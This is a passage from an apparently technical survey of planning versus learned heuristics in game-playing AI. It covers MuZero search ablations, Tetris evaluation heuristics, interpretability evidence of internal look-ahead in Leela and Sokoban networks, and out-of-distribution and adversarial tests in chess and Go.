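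To train the simulator, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play and feeds in the next five actions. It adjusts all three functions so that the predicted rewards match the real ones, and it trains the action probabilities and values much as AlphaZero does. The hidden state doesn't have to describe the screen, so it can omit the background colour if that never affects the score.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and was slightly stronger in Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041 per cent of a human tester's, compared with 1,921 per cent for R2D2, the best earlier program, which learned without a simulator.

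MuZero's advantage was larger with limited data. A version called MuZero Reanalyze repeatedly searched old games with the latest network to produce better training targets. With 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of continuous play, it had a median score of 731 per cent. The best program without a simulator reached 431 per cent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces later work on learning from less data and on games with chance partly to MuZero.

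These scores don't show how much search helped during play, so Schrittwieser and colleagues varied the amount of search while keeping the trained networks fixed. In Go, MuZero played as well as a search that used the exact rules, even at ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as its searches in training. In Atari, more simulations improved the scores only slightly, and the gain levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero already did well with one simulation, which means playing the policy network's choice.

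They suggest that the simulator may be less accurate in Atari than in Go, and that the policy network may have absorbed most of what the search could add. An exact simulator should make the search much more useful if simulator errors are holding it back, but should make little difference if the network has already learned what the search would find.

### Planning in training and planning in play

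In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues tested this as part of a larger study of MuZero. Their eight tasks were the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a small maze game called Minipacman, Sokoban, 9×9 Go, and three problems of controlling a simulated body.

MuZero uses search to set the targets its policy network learns from, to choose actions while it gathers training data, and to choose actions when it plays for its final score. Hamrick and colleagues switched these uses on and off. When search was off for setting targets, the program looked one step ahead instead, and when it was off for choosing actions, the program used the policy network. In the table, 0 is an untrained network's score and 100 is the full program's.

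| Search sets training targets | Search chooses training actions | Search chooses final actions | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 46.7 |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5 |
| No | Yes | No | 66.7 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100 |

Using search during training, both to choose actions and to improve the training targets, added 43.6 points. Searching in the final games added another 9.7. Search helps training partly because better actions take the program to situations it would otherwise rarely see. In most of the tasks, including both Atari games, this effect mattered more than the improved targets.

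Results varied widely around the median. Search during the final games helped a lot in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging a two-part pendulum upright, but only slightly in most other tasks. Even in Sokoban, which people usually solve by planning ahead, the trained policy network did nearly as well without search.

The searches used in training could also be shallow. Looking only two steps ahead produced reasonably good networks even in Sokoban and Go, although deeper searches produced better ones. In Minipacman, deep searches made the trained network worse.

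Hamrick and colleagues then replaced the learned simulator with the real one in the seven tasks other than Go. With 25, 125 or 625 simulations, the median score was only about 2 points higher than the full program's. Simulator errors therefore can't be the main reason search added so little in most of these tasks.

The evidence is less clear for Atari. Ms. Pacman's score more than doubled with 625 simulations in the exact simulator, but longer searches did not help in Hero. The exact simulator also revealed hidden information, such as when the ghosts in Ms. Pacman would stop being safe to eat, so a player restricted to the screen might gain much less from search.

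Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained the same kind of network as MuZero's by Q-learning on Ms. Pacman, with no search in training or play. It learned more slowly than MuZero and levelled off at a much lower score, so a small gain from search doesn't mean that MuZero could have learned equally well without it.

### How errors grow with depth

A learned simulator builds each prediction on the previous one. Its second imagined step starts from the state that the first step predicted, so it inherits the first error and adds its own. Suppose each step adds an error of $e$ and multiplies the existing error by $L$. After $k$ steps, the total is

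$$E_k=e\,(1+L+\cdots+L^{k-1})=e\,\frac{L^k-1}{L-1}$$

when $L$ is not 1. With $e=0.01$ and $L=1.2$, the error is 0.07 after five steps, 0.26 after ten and 1.87 after twenty. With $L=0.8$, it never exceeds 0.05. Errors grow quickly where small differences soon matter, for example when Ms. Pacman reaches a corridor just before or just after a ghost.

MuZero is vulnerable to this because it trains on only five simulated steps at a time, while its searches can go deeper. Its simulator also predicts a single next state for each action, although the ghosts in Minipacman move at random.

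Hamrick and colleagues found some signs of compounding error. When they gave the trained programs 625 simulations with the learned simulator, far more than in training, the median score was 4.7 points lower than that of the full program with its usual search. Scores rose slightly in Acrobot and Sokoban but fell in Minipacman.

They also trained Minipacman players on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned simulator, scores rose very slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. With the exact simulator, scores were somewhat higher, especially for players trained on few mazes, and didn't start to fall until 3,125 simulations. Even the best scores were well below what a player could reach by training directly on the new mazes.

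Since an exact simulator only delayed the decline, the value and policy networks must have contributed to it too. Another experiment shows the value network's errors more clearly. Hamrick and colleagues replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which examines every action regardless of what the policy network recommends. Sokoban has five actions per turn, so five simulations are enough to look one step ahead at each and pick the one with the highest value. This player did much worse than the policy network alone, even though the simulator was exact.

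In chess, by contrast, every network in the earlier comparison played better with one-ply look-ahead than with a single pass. In Sokoban, MuZero's value network seems to have had little training on actions that its policy rarely chose, and it overestimated some of them. This makes breadth-first search vulnerable to the optimiser's curse, which MuZero's normal search largely avoids by following the policy network.

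Hamrick and colleagues conclude that planning alone doesn't make a player generalise well. In a new maze, search has poor guidance if the value and policy networks fail, and may be unnecessary if they work well.

### Why Tetris needs so little search

Tetris programs can play for a very long time while planning only the current piece. A typical program uses one-ply look-ahead. It considers every place the piece could land, scores each resulting board with a simple heuristic, a weighted sum of features, and chooses the best placement.

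Algorta and Şimşek (2019), in *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning*, describe an evaluation by Pierre Dellacherie, who called himself an average player and set the weights by trial and error:

$$\begin{aligned}V={}&-4\times\text{holes}-\text{wells}-\text{row transitions}\\&-\text{column transitions}-\text{landing height}+\text{eroded cells}\end{aligned}$$

Holes are empty cells with a filled cell above them. Wells are narrow gaps open at the top, and deeper ones count for more. Transitions are changes between filled and empty cells along a row or column, so a ragged board has many. The eroded-cells feature raises a placement's score for completing rows.

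This formula cleared an average of 660,000 lines per game. Later programs that learned weights for similar features averaged 35 million and 51 million lines. These figures are only roughly comparable, because small rule differences greatly affect scores. The program that reached 51 million lines used simulated continuations to find good placements during training, but played with fixed weights. As in Hamrick and colleagues' experiments, look-ahead helped train a player that hardly used it afterwards.

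The simple formulas work partly because many placements are easy to rule out. *Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris* (Şimşek, Algorta and Kothiyal, 2016) identifies three conditions that let a player choose well without knowing the exact weights.

*Simple dominance* means one placement is better than another on at least one feature and worse on none. To check this, a player needs to know only whether each feature is good or bad. *Cumulative dominance* also requires knowing how the features rank in importance. The player goes from the most important feature to the least, adding the first placement's advantages and subtracting its disadvantages. If the running total is never negative and is positive at least once, the first placement is better. *Noncompensation* means the most important feature on which two placements differ decides the choice, because the less important ones can't outweigh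 it. Take-the-best relies on the same condition when it ignores all but one clue.

Suppose a piece can land in four places, with the feature counts below. None of the four placements completes a row, and a lower count is better for every feature.

| Placement | Holes | Row transitions | Column transitions | Wells | Landing height | Dellacherie's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | 10 | 3 | 4 | −37 |
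| B | 1 | 22 | 12 | 3 | 4 | −45 |
| C | 1 | 22 | 12 | 1 | 3 | −42 |
| D | 1 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 3 | −39 |

A simply dominates B because it is better on the first three features and equal on the others. C has fewer wells and a lower landing height than A, so neither simply dominates the other. But if the columns run from most to least important, the running total of A's advantage over C stays positive, at 1, 3, 5, 3 and 2, so A cumulatively dominates C. Any weights that follow that order of importance would therefore give A the better score.

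Against D, A's running total is 1, 1, 3, 0 and −1, so cumulative dominance doesn't apply. A still wins under Dellacherie's weights because its one-hole advantage is worth 4 points, while the other features give D only a 2-point advantage. The decision is noncompensatory, so a player who looked only at holes would have chosen correctly.

A Tetris player has a median of 17 possible placements. According to Algorta and Şimşek, eliminating the simply dominated ones reduces the median to 3, and eliminating the cumulatively dominated ones reduces it to 1. So in at least half of decisions, a player who knows the direction and order of the features has only one candidate left. Noncompensation is common too. Şimşek (2013) found all three conditions to be prevalent in 51 natural environments, so they aren't peculiar to Tetris.

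Dominance also makes it easier to learn good weights. In *Iterative Policy-Space Expansion in Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtenberg and Şimşek (2019) built a program that first learns whether each feature is good or bad. For every piece, it simulates ten short continuations of each placement and picks the placement that clears the most lines on average. It then records whether that placement tends to have more or less of each feature than the alternatives. Once the evidence for a feature is statistically significant, the program gives that feature a weight of +1 or −1.

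At this stage, the program is tallying, much like the rule Gigerenzer and Brighton tested. It begins to adjust the weights only once it has learned the direction of every feature. On a 10×10 board, it learned faster than the other programs that started without the directions, and it soon approached the performance of one that had been given them.

Looking further ahead may still help in Tetris despite these results. Dominance identifies the placement that a weighted sum of features would rank highest, but a different placement may be best over the rest of the game. Şimşek and colleagues also observed simple dominance in backgammon, where Bertsekas credits rollouts with much of TD-Gammon's strength. Algorta and Şimşek note that existing Tetris programs fall far short of expert humans playing without time pressure.

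Knowing the next piece in Tetris may help a great deal. One program that used this information cleared an average of 480 million lines, although Algorta and Şimşek don't consider this comparable with results from programs that know only the current piece. With 17 placements for each of two known pieces, a program has about 289 combinations to check. If the next piece is unknown, it has to consider all seven shapes.

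Planning may matter more under scoring rules that give extra points for clearing four lines at once. To earn them, a player has to leave a deep well open, which Dellacherie's formula penalises, and wait for a long piece.

Even ordinary Tetris can look harder if difficulty is defined differently. Haile and Sibert (2025), in *Decisions in Tetris are Often Hard*, call a decision easy if one placement scores clearly higher than the others, and harder as the number of plausible placements grows. A choice among three nearly equal placements is hard in this sense, but picking the wrong one may make little difference to the game.

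### Adding search in 2048

Like Tetris, the puzzle game 2048 has one player, simple rules and random events, but strong 2048 programs combine a learned evaluator with expectimax search. The player slides numbered tiles around a 4×4 grid, and equal tiles merge when they meet. After each slide, a new tile appears in a random empty cell, either a 2 (with probability 0.9) or a 4 (with probability 0.1).

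Suppose one slide leaves a single empty cell. A 2 appearing there allows further merges and leads to an expected 10,000 more points, but a 4 ends the game at once. The slide is therefore worth

$$0.9\times10{,}000+0.1\times0=9{,}000$$

Suppose a player in 2048 can choose between two slides. The first ends the game if the next tile is a 4 and is worth less than the second, which is worth 9,500 points. If the learned evaluator rates the first slide at 9,800 and the second correctly, a player without search chooses the first. An expectimax search considers both possible tiles after the first slide, finds that a 4 ends the game, and corrects the mistake if its estimate after a 2 is accurate.

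The search uses exact probabilities and rules, so it accumulates no simulator error. It also takes little compute at shallow depths. With six empty cells, there are at most four slides with 12 possible outcomes each, so looking one turn further multiplies the work by at most 48. In Tetris, seven possible shapes with 17 placements each would multiply it by about 119.

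## Whether trained networks look ahead internally

A program is called "searchless" when it runs no search around its network, but the network's layers may still work out what will follow a candidate move. If they do, the network's success in single-pass play doesn't show that learned heuristics are enough without search. Vendrov's argument about fixed computation suggests that internal search is less likely in chess networks than in Sokoban networks, and researchers have since studied the internal computations of both.

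### Probes, ablation and patching

A network turns its input into lists of numbers called *activations*, and each layer calculates new activations from earlier ones. *Probing* tests whether the activations contain particular information, such as a future move. Researchers train a small model, the probe, to predict that information from the activations alone. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it, and the probe may have worked out part of the answer itself. To check for the second problem, researchers train the same probe on the activations of an untrained network or on the raw position.

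*Ablation* tests whether a component affects the network's choice by setting the component's output to zero and measuring what changes. *Activation patching*, which is more selective, copies the activations at one place in the network from a run on one position into a run on a nearly identical position. If the network's choice changes a lot, the copied activations held important information about how the two positions differ.

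The chess studies measure these effects in log odds. If the network gives the correct move a probability of $p$, its log odds are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A reduction of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent.

### Future moves inside Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) examines T82, the Leela network in the earlier table of ratings. It has 15 layers and keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. It scores a move using only the final activations of the squares where the move starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves in the activations of the squares those moves involve.

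In one of the study's puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third ply, which the study calls two turns ahead. The network receives only the starting position. If it looks ahead, the activations on h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

The researchers selected puzzles in which look-ahead was likely and easy to detect. Starting with 900,000 Lichess puzzles of at least three plies, they discarded any in which a much smaller Leela network gave more than 10 per cent probability to one of the player's correct moves. Of the rest, they kept only those in which T82 gave every correct move at least 50 per cent and the small network gave the opponent's reply a high probability. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 per cent. In 83 per cent of these, the opponent's reply landed on the same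 square as the player's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47 per cent before the selection.

The first evidence came from patching. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the position, such as adding a pawn, that stopped T82 from favouring the correct move but hardly affected the small network's choice. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original run, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third ply lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

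The second line of evidence concerns the network's attention heads. Each head calculates 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares, which set how much information one square receives from the other. One head in layer 12 often passed information from the third ply's landing square to the first ply's landing square. When Jenner and colleagues set the weight between those two squares to zero, the correct move's log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

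Jenner and colleagues also found 78 attention heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In the example, the rook heads could pass on information about what a rook on h4 would attack. For the square where the third ply lands, they blocked the information leaving through the heads that match the piece moving there. This lowered the correct move's log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles they tested this way. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference.

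Finally, they trained a probe to predict the square where the third ply lands from the starting position's activations. Given the square where the first ply lands, the probe was 92 per cent accurate. The same kind of probe was 15 per cent accurate on a network with random parameters.

These results are good evidence that a future move influences the network's choice in the selected puzzles, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary positions. The 92 per cent figure applies to puzzles with forced lines that the network solves, and all the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle, so they don't claim that the network compares several lines.

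### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for later moves in the same network. The paper describes look-ahead of up to seven moves, but it counts each player's move separately, so the seventh move is the first player's fourth. Probes found the seventh move's landing square more often in this network than in a random one, though their accuracy was low. Patching showed that the fifth move influenced the first in most of the groups of five-move puzzles.

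The layer 12 head from the earlier study seems to do a similar job at different distances. It responds most when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to and the player then moves somewhere else. This can happen in plies one to three or three to five. The network seems to have some reusable mechanism for following a line of play, not just a separate rule for each distance.

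But the mechanism depends heavily on the type of position. The layer 12 head matters more when the line ends in checkmate, and another head matters more when it doesn't. In puzzles where all three plies land on different squares, patching any single head has little effect. A collection of tactical patterns might need separate parts for these cases, but a general look-ahead procedure wouldn't obviously need them.

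Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which the network split its probability about evenly between two good first moves. Changing the activations on the square where one line's third ply lands often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. This is the most direct evidence that Leela considers more than one line of play. However, the network's move probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, so anything that lowers one move's score makes the others more probable. The network may follow the two lines separately and compare them only when it turns their scores into probabilities.

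*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* supports the idea that the calculations for different moves are largely separate. It breaks the newer Leela network BT4 into *features*, small units of calculation that respond to things such as a knight's possible moves or a threat of mate. The researchers listed the 100 features with the most influence on each of the network's top two moves. Of the features on at least one list, an average of 7 per cent were on both, or about 13 features. In positions where the network strongly preferred one move, this overlap was under 2 per cent.

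Separate calculations needn't involve look-ahead, since a player relying entirely on heuristics could also score each move separately. The paper's main example looks more like local rules than search. White can mate in one by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of only 29 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for a pawn capture. Its features for the mate include the bishop's control of h7 and the squares that Black's rook defends. Copying the rook-defence feature onto h7, as if the rook protected that pawn, reduced the probability of the mate to 9 per cent.

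Removing White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, raised the probability BT4 gave the mating queen move to 92 per cent. A program that played the queen move on an internal board and checked whether Black had a legal reply would give the same answer with or without that pawn. This is one chosen position, and the same paper describes an example in which BT4 does appear to look ahead.

Using deeper layers doesn't necessarily mean that a network is searching further ahead. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players and takes a rating as one of its inputs. Raising that rating from 700 to 2500 moved the calculations behind several kinds of fork (a move that attacks two pieces at once) between 0.5 and 0.9 layers deeper. If the extra depth came from looking further ahead,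 the calculations behind longer mates should have shifted more than those behind shorter ones. Litman found no such pattern across mates in one, two and three, and even the calculations behind blunders moved deeper.

### Solutions that the last layers override

A network may compute the right move and still play another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many puzzles in which T82 ranked the correct move first at an intermediate layer but a wrong move first in its final output. They obtained the intermediate ranking by switching off what the later layers add and sending the activations to the policy output.

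The network's play improves most in its last few layers. Choosing moves from layer 5 gave a tournament rating of 993, layer 10 gave 1082, layer 13 gave 1670, and the full network 2268. In one mate in two, the early layers ranked queen moves highest and then captures, layer 9 ranked a check highest, and layer 12 a quiet rook move. The correct knight sacrifice ranked first only in the final output. The look-ahead signals that Jenner and colleagues found are strongest around layers 10 to 12, just before the largest gains in strength, although this timing doesn't prove that look-ahead causes the gains.

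Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 overridden puzzles, using much the same selection method as the earlier study. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of the puzzles, and in 68 per cent the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one, neither a capture nor a check.

They repeated the earlier tests and found the same signs of look-ahead. A probe predicted the third ply's landing square in up to 79 per cent of the overridden puzzles, compared with 90 per cent of solved ones. Patching that square affected the correct move's log odds in the same way as before, though less strongly.

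Look-ahead may not have produced the correct move in every case. The early and middle layers favour aggressive moves, and the solutions to these puzzles are usually checks or captures, so a weak layer can often pick the correct move just because it is aggressive. Sandmann and colleagues tested this on 2,068 puzzles in which patching detected look-ahead and the correct move was still first in the second-to-last layer. They cut the single connection in the layer 12 head that carries information from the third ply back to the first. The correct move lost first place in 30 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent when they cut all the head's other connections. Cutting a similar connection in a layer 13 head as well raised the figure to 44 per cent. These are minimum estimates, because the information can take other routes.

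Sandmann and colleagues think the last layers override these solutions because of a learned preference for safe play. To test this, they *steered* the network by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its activations, which made it give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. With this change at layer 13, the network solved 71.7 per cent of 8,595 puzzles whose solutions had been overridden and that they hadn't used to choose the settings.

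On a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let the network solve 519 that it had failed, but made it fail 129 that it had solved. The changed network solved 62.4 per cent of the overridden puzzles in this set and 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved, which implies that about 240 of the 519 new solutions had not appeared in any layer. Steering must therefore do more than uncover solutions that the network had already found. It may partly work by encouraging sacrifices and other forcing moves, which are correct far more often in puzzles than in games. Sandmann and colleagues found that a preference for particular types of move explained only some of the improvement.

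Sandmann and colleagues ran the kind of search that Leela used to produce training examples, and on average it gave the correct move 93 per cent of its visits, so the training target did not cause the network's mistakes. If these positions had appeared in training, the network would have learned to play the solution. Playing safely probably worked well in the positions it did see.

### What a one-ply check would repair

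In 97.0 per cent of the overridden puzzles, T82's value output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. A one-ply search of only those two moves would therefore nearly always pick the correct one. But a real program isn't given those two moves in advance, so the correct move has to be rated highest among all the legal moves.

The 97 per cent is therefore an upper limit on what one-ply look-ahead with these win estimates could fix. If a position had 29 other moves, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of getting a higher estimate than the correct move, the correct move would come first only 75 per cent of the time. The real figure could be higher or lower, since a network's errors aren't independent and some moves are much easier to reject than others.

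One-ply look-ahead would probably repair most of these mistakes. The value output gave the player an average win probability of 76 per cent after the correct move, far more than after typical drawing or losing alternatives. In Monroe and colleagues' tests, switching Chessformer from its policy output to one-ply look-ahead removed more than half of its puzzle errors overall.

Sandmann and colleagues ran the full Leela engine on the overridden puzzles to measure how often tree search corrects the error. They counted a puzzle as solved if the engine played the correct first move.

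| Search limit (positions) | Overridden puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 8 | 53.7% |
| 32 | 78.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% |
| 800 | 97.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% |

The first row is zero because a one-position search plays the network's top move, which was wrong in all these puzzles. A search of 32 positions uses about as many network evaluations as one-ply look-ahead, but many of them go to lines that begin with the network's preferred move. This delays finding the correct move, although a longer search nearly always finds it.

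The value output also shows the limits of the network's internal look-ahead. In the starting positions of the overridden puzzles, the network estimated the player's chance of winning at 22 per cent on average. The estimate rose to 76 per cent after the correct move. Programmed search can make that move and run the whole network again on the resulting position, which the network can't do within a single pass.

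### Plans in Sokoban

Researchers have a better chance of finding internal search in networks that play Sokoban. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Most studies have used DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each action. It also keeps some activations from one action to the next, because it is recurrent. Vendrov considered internal search more plausible in recurrent networks. DRC learns from reward, without a programmed search or a simulator to plan with.

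The network's behaviour already suggested planning. It rivals programs with explicit search, such as MuZero, and can handle different numbers of boxes. Its solve rate improves by 4.7 per cent when it processes the opening position ten times before acting. Each time, it makes three passes through three layers, so it gets 90 layers of computation instead of 9. But a complicated set of heuristics might also benefit from extra processing, so the behaviour alone doesn't show how the network finds its moves.

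Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for planning: the network must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. They trained a DRC network on 8×8 puzzles with four boxes. For each square, they used probes to look for the direction, if any, from which the player would next step onto it and the direction, if any, in which the player would next push a box off it.

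Each probe received only the 32 activations for one square in one layer. It predicted these directions far better than a similar probe that received the puzzle itself. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, with occasional gaps.

Bush and colleagues could also watch the routes change as the network processed a puzzle. In one example, the network first planned a short route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the first was impossible. In others, it extended routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, working on several parts of the plan at once. They compare this to *bidirectional search*, which explores from the start and the goal until the two sides meet. They chose these examples by hand, but they also showed that changing the activations that represent a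 plan could steer the player. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra computation.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how another DRC network builds its plans. The network's activations form 96 *channels*, each with one number for every square. The paper identifies 59 of these as *path channels*, which record future movements. For example, a high number on a square in a "box right" channel means the network plans to push a box right from that square.

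To test whether the network relied on these stored plans, the researchers repeatedly erased what the path channels had kept from earlier steps, though the network could still recalculate those channels' values from the current position. Its solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they erased the other 37 channels in the same way. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference wasn't mainly due to the number of channels.

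Taufeeque and colleagues also rewrote the network's plans by changing the box and player path channels. In a test on 10,000 moves, this made the network take a different action, chosen by the researchers, 88 per cent of the time. Changing only the box channels worked 86 per cent of the time, and changing only the player channels worked 53 per cent of the time. The player channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test included both situations.

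The network builds a route by repeatedly applying small sets of weights to neighbouring squares. If a box can move right from one square, these weights add a rightward move on the next square, so the route grows one square at a time. Other weights add turns, but they are weaker, so the network tends to continue straight while it can. A similar process works backwards from the targets.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers that stop a route from growing. The same weights can carry these numbers back along the route, which erases its last few steps and lets another route take over. When two routes conflict, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other. The weights thus contain a partial, learned model of how boxes move.

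Taufeeque and colleagues used this explanation to make the network, which had trained only on 10×10 boards, solve a 40×40 puzzle. Long routes tended to fade before they were complete, so the researchers multiplied the route-building weights by 1.4. This was a single demonstration, but the result would be hard to explain if those weights had nothing to do with planning. The researchers also found similar channels and weights in four other DRC networks that they trained separately.

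These findings suggest that MuZero's policy network might have learned to plan internally, which could be another reason Hamrick and colleagues found that it played Sokoban nearly as well without tree search. However, neither Sokoban study examined MuZero's network, which has a different design.

### Tracking the present board in Othello

A network can also represent a position accurately without looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues note that networks trained on lists of moves have learned to track the current board in Othello and chess. These networks have to work out the position from the moves so far, whereas Leela receives it directly.

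In Othello, a player captures a line of the opponent's discs by enclosing it between two of their own. A network could track the board with a general procedure that applies this rule in every direction after each move, or with a large collection of local rules. One local rule might be that if Black plays on c4 when d4 is white and e4 is black, d4 becomes black. With enough of these rules, the network could represent nearly every board correctly without the general procedure.

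Reading the board correctly with a probe doesn't show which of these two methods a network uses. Probes for future moves in chess have the same problem, because a network could use many local rules to predict a likely third ply. Sandmann and colleagues cite a similar finding that language models can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a general method.

### Patterns, single lines and search

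In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6, a network might find the right move in three ways. For example, it might have stored the pattern that sacrificing a knight near the king is often good when the capture opens a file for a rook. The activations on h4 would then matter because the pattern includes the rook's route, even if the network never worked out what happens after the capture.

Alternatively, the network might follow a single line, representing the knight move, the capture and the rook move, then using the result to judge the first move. To search, the network would also have to compare several lines by where they lead, which in chess includes lines with different replies by the opponent.

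| Study | Evidence of looking ahead | Evidence of comparing alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Jenner and colleagues, Leela | A future move influences the first move in selected puzzles | Not tested |
| Cruz, Leela | Some influence from later moves, weakening with distance | Two lines affect the choice, but possibly only through their final scores |
| *Tracing the Thought*, Leela | Mostly local features for attack and defence, with one example of look-ahead | Separate calculations for the top two moves |
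| Sandmann and colleagues, Leela | Look-ahead contributes to some correct moves that the network then rejects | Not tested |
| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | Connected routes for the boxes | The network replaces routes that fail |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, Sokoban | Routes that grow step by step, using learned weights for movement | Conflicting routes compete, and blocked ones give way to others |

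The evidence fits the idea that Leela follows a single line of moves better than the idea that it uses a fixed pattern for each puzzle, since the same attention head carries information back from different distances. But Cruz says the experiments can't settle whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The case for search is particularly weak for the opponent's moves. Probes can find these moves in the activations, but when they land on different squares from the network's own moves, patching those squares has little direct effect on the network's choice.

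One could test for search by changing a puzzle so that a different reply from the opponent refutes the first move. If the network searches, the new reply should appear in its activations and cause it to reject the move. Patching those activations could then show whether the rejection depends on that reply. The test would need many unusual positions, since the network may have learned common refutations as patterns.

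The Sokoban networks come much closer to search because they build routes, reject those that fail and try others. However, they work with routes on a single board and don't seem to build a tree of complete future positions as MCTS does. Sokoban also has no opponent, so the networks don't have to account for replies. Their success is therefore poor evidence that heuristics can replace planning, even though no one programmed them to search.

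The chess evidence is less damaging to the case for learned heuristics. None of these studies reports how much weaker Leela plays in full games without its look-ahead components, so we can't say how much of its single-pass rating depends on them. Adding programmed search still made the same T82 network much stronger, so these components don't replace it.

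## Unfamiliar positions, opponents and goals

One argument for search is that it handles unfamiliar situations better than learned heuristics do. These include unusual positions, opponents who look for the program's weaknesses, and goals that differ from the one in training.

### Chess from unusual positions

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict Stockfish's best move from the ChessBench data. They first removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as positions with three white queens or with both of a player's bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on positions of these kinds and on starting positions from Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. The most extreme test gave White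 2 to 4 rooks and 3 to 15 knights against a lone king.

| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 56% | 94% |
| Extra pieces | 97% | 30% | 43% |
| Bishops on the same colour | 98% | 31% | 50% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96% | 23% | 89% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90% | 2% | 14% |

The network had clearly learned how the pieces move, since nothing in the program stopped it from choosing illegal moves. The quality of its moves is harder to judge from the table. Mészáros and colleagues note that the network and Stockfish effectively choose among only 12 moves in the shuffled starting positions, so a random choice would be in Stockfish's top ten about 83 per cent of the time. But with a dozen knights against a lone king, many moves should win, so a move that differs from Stockfish's need not be a mistake.

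Puzzles avoid some of this difficulty because they usually have only one good move. The network solved 58.8 per cent of 1,000 ordinary puzzles and 54.7 per cent of 1,000 with unfamiliar material, a difference that could be partly due to chance.

Full games showed a larger drop. Mészáros and colleagues played the network against Stockfish at its five weakest levels, which add noise to the search. The network was rated 115 Elo points above level 2 in ordinary chess but 124 points below it in Chess960, so its expected score against that level fell from 66 to 33 per cent. Ruoss and colleagues' small searchless network (9 million parameters) also had a lower Lichess rating in Chess960 (1539, against other programs) than in ordinary blitz (2054), although ratings for different variants aren't directly comparable.

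The network of Mészáros and colleagues played both people and programs on Lichess, where it was rated 1550 in ordinary chess and 1571 in Chess960. They suggest that shuffling the starting pieces makes play harder for people too, because people rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns. Stockfish, by contrast, searches in the same way from any starting position.

These results support the claim that search generalises better to new positions, at least when the opening is unfamiliar. But Monroe and Chalmers found that their networks recognised trapped pieces and fortresses that conventional engines struggle with, so the advantage doesn't extend to every unusual position.

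### A blind spot in Go

An opponent who looks for weaknesses can steer the game towards the positions a program judges least accurately. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such opponents, called *adversaries*, against a fixed copy of KataGo. Each adversary had its own network and tree search, but it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An ordinary program uses its own network to predict its opponent's replies.

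The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo seemed far ahead. Two passes in a row end a game of Go, and the computer rules in use gave KataGo no points for areas that still contained stray enemy stones.

A little search mostly prevented this mistake. At 16 visits per move (a visit is one simulation), the adversary won only 8 per cent of games, even when it modelled KataGo's search exactly. This is probably because the mistake lies two plies from the end of the game. A search that tries passing, followed by the opponent's pass, reaches a finished game and scores it by the rules instead of relying on the network's estimate. The adversary may also have done worse because it had trained only against KataGo without search.

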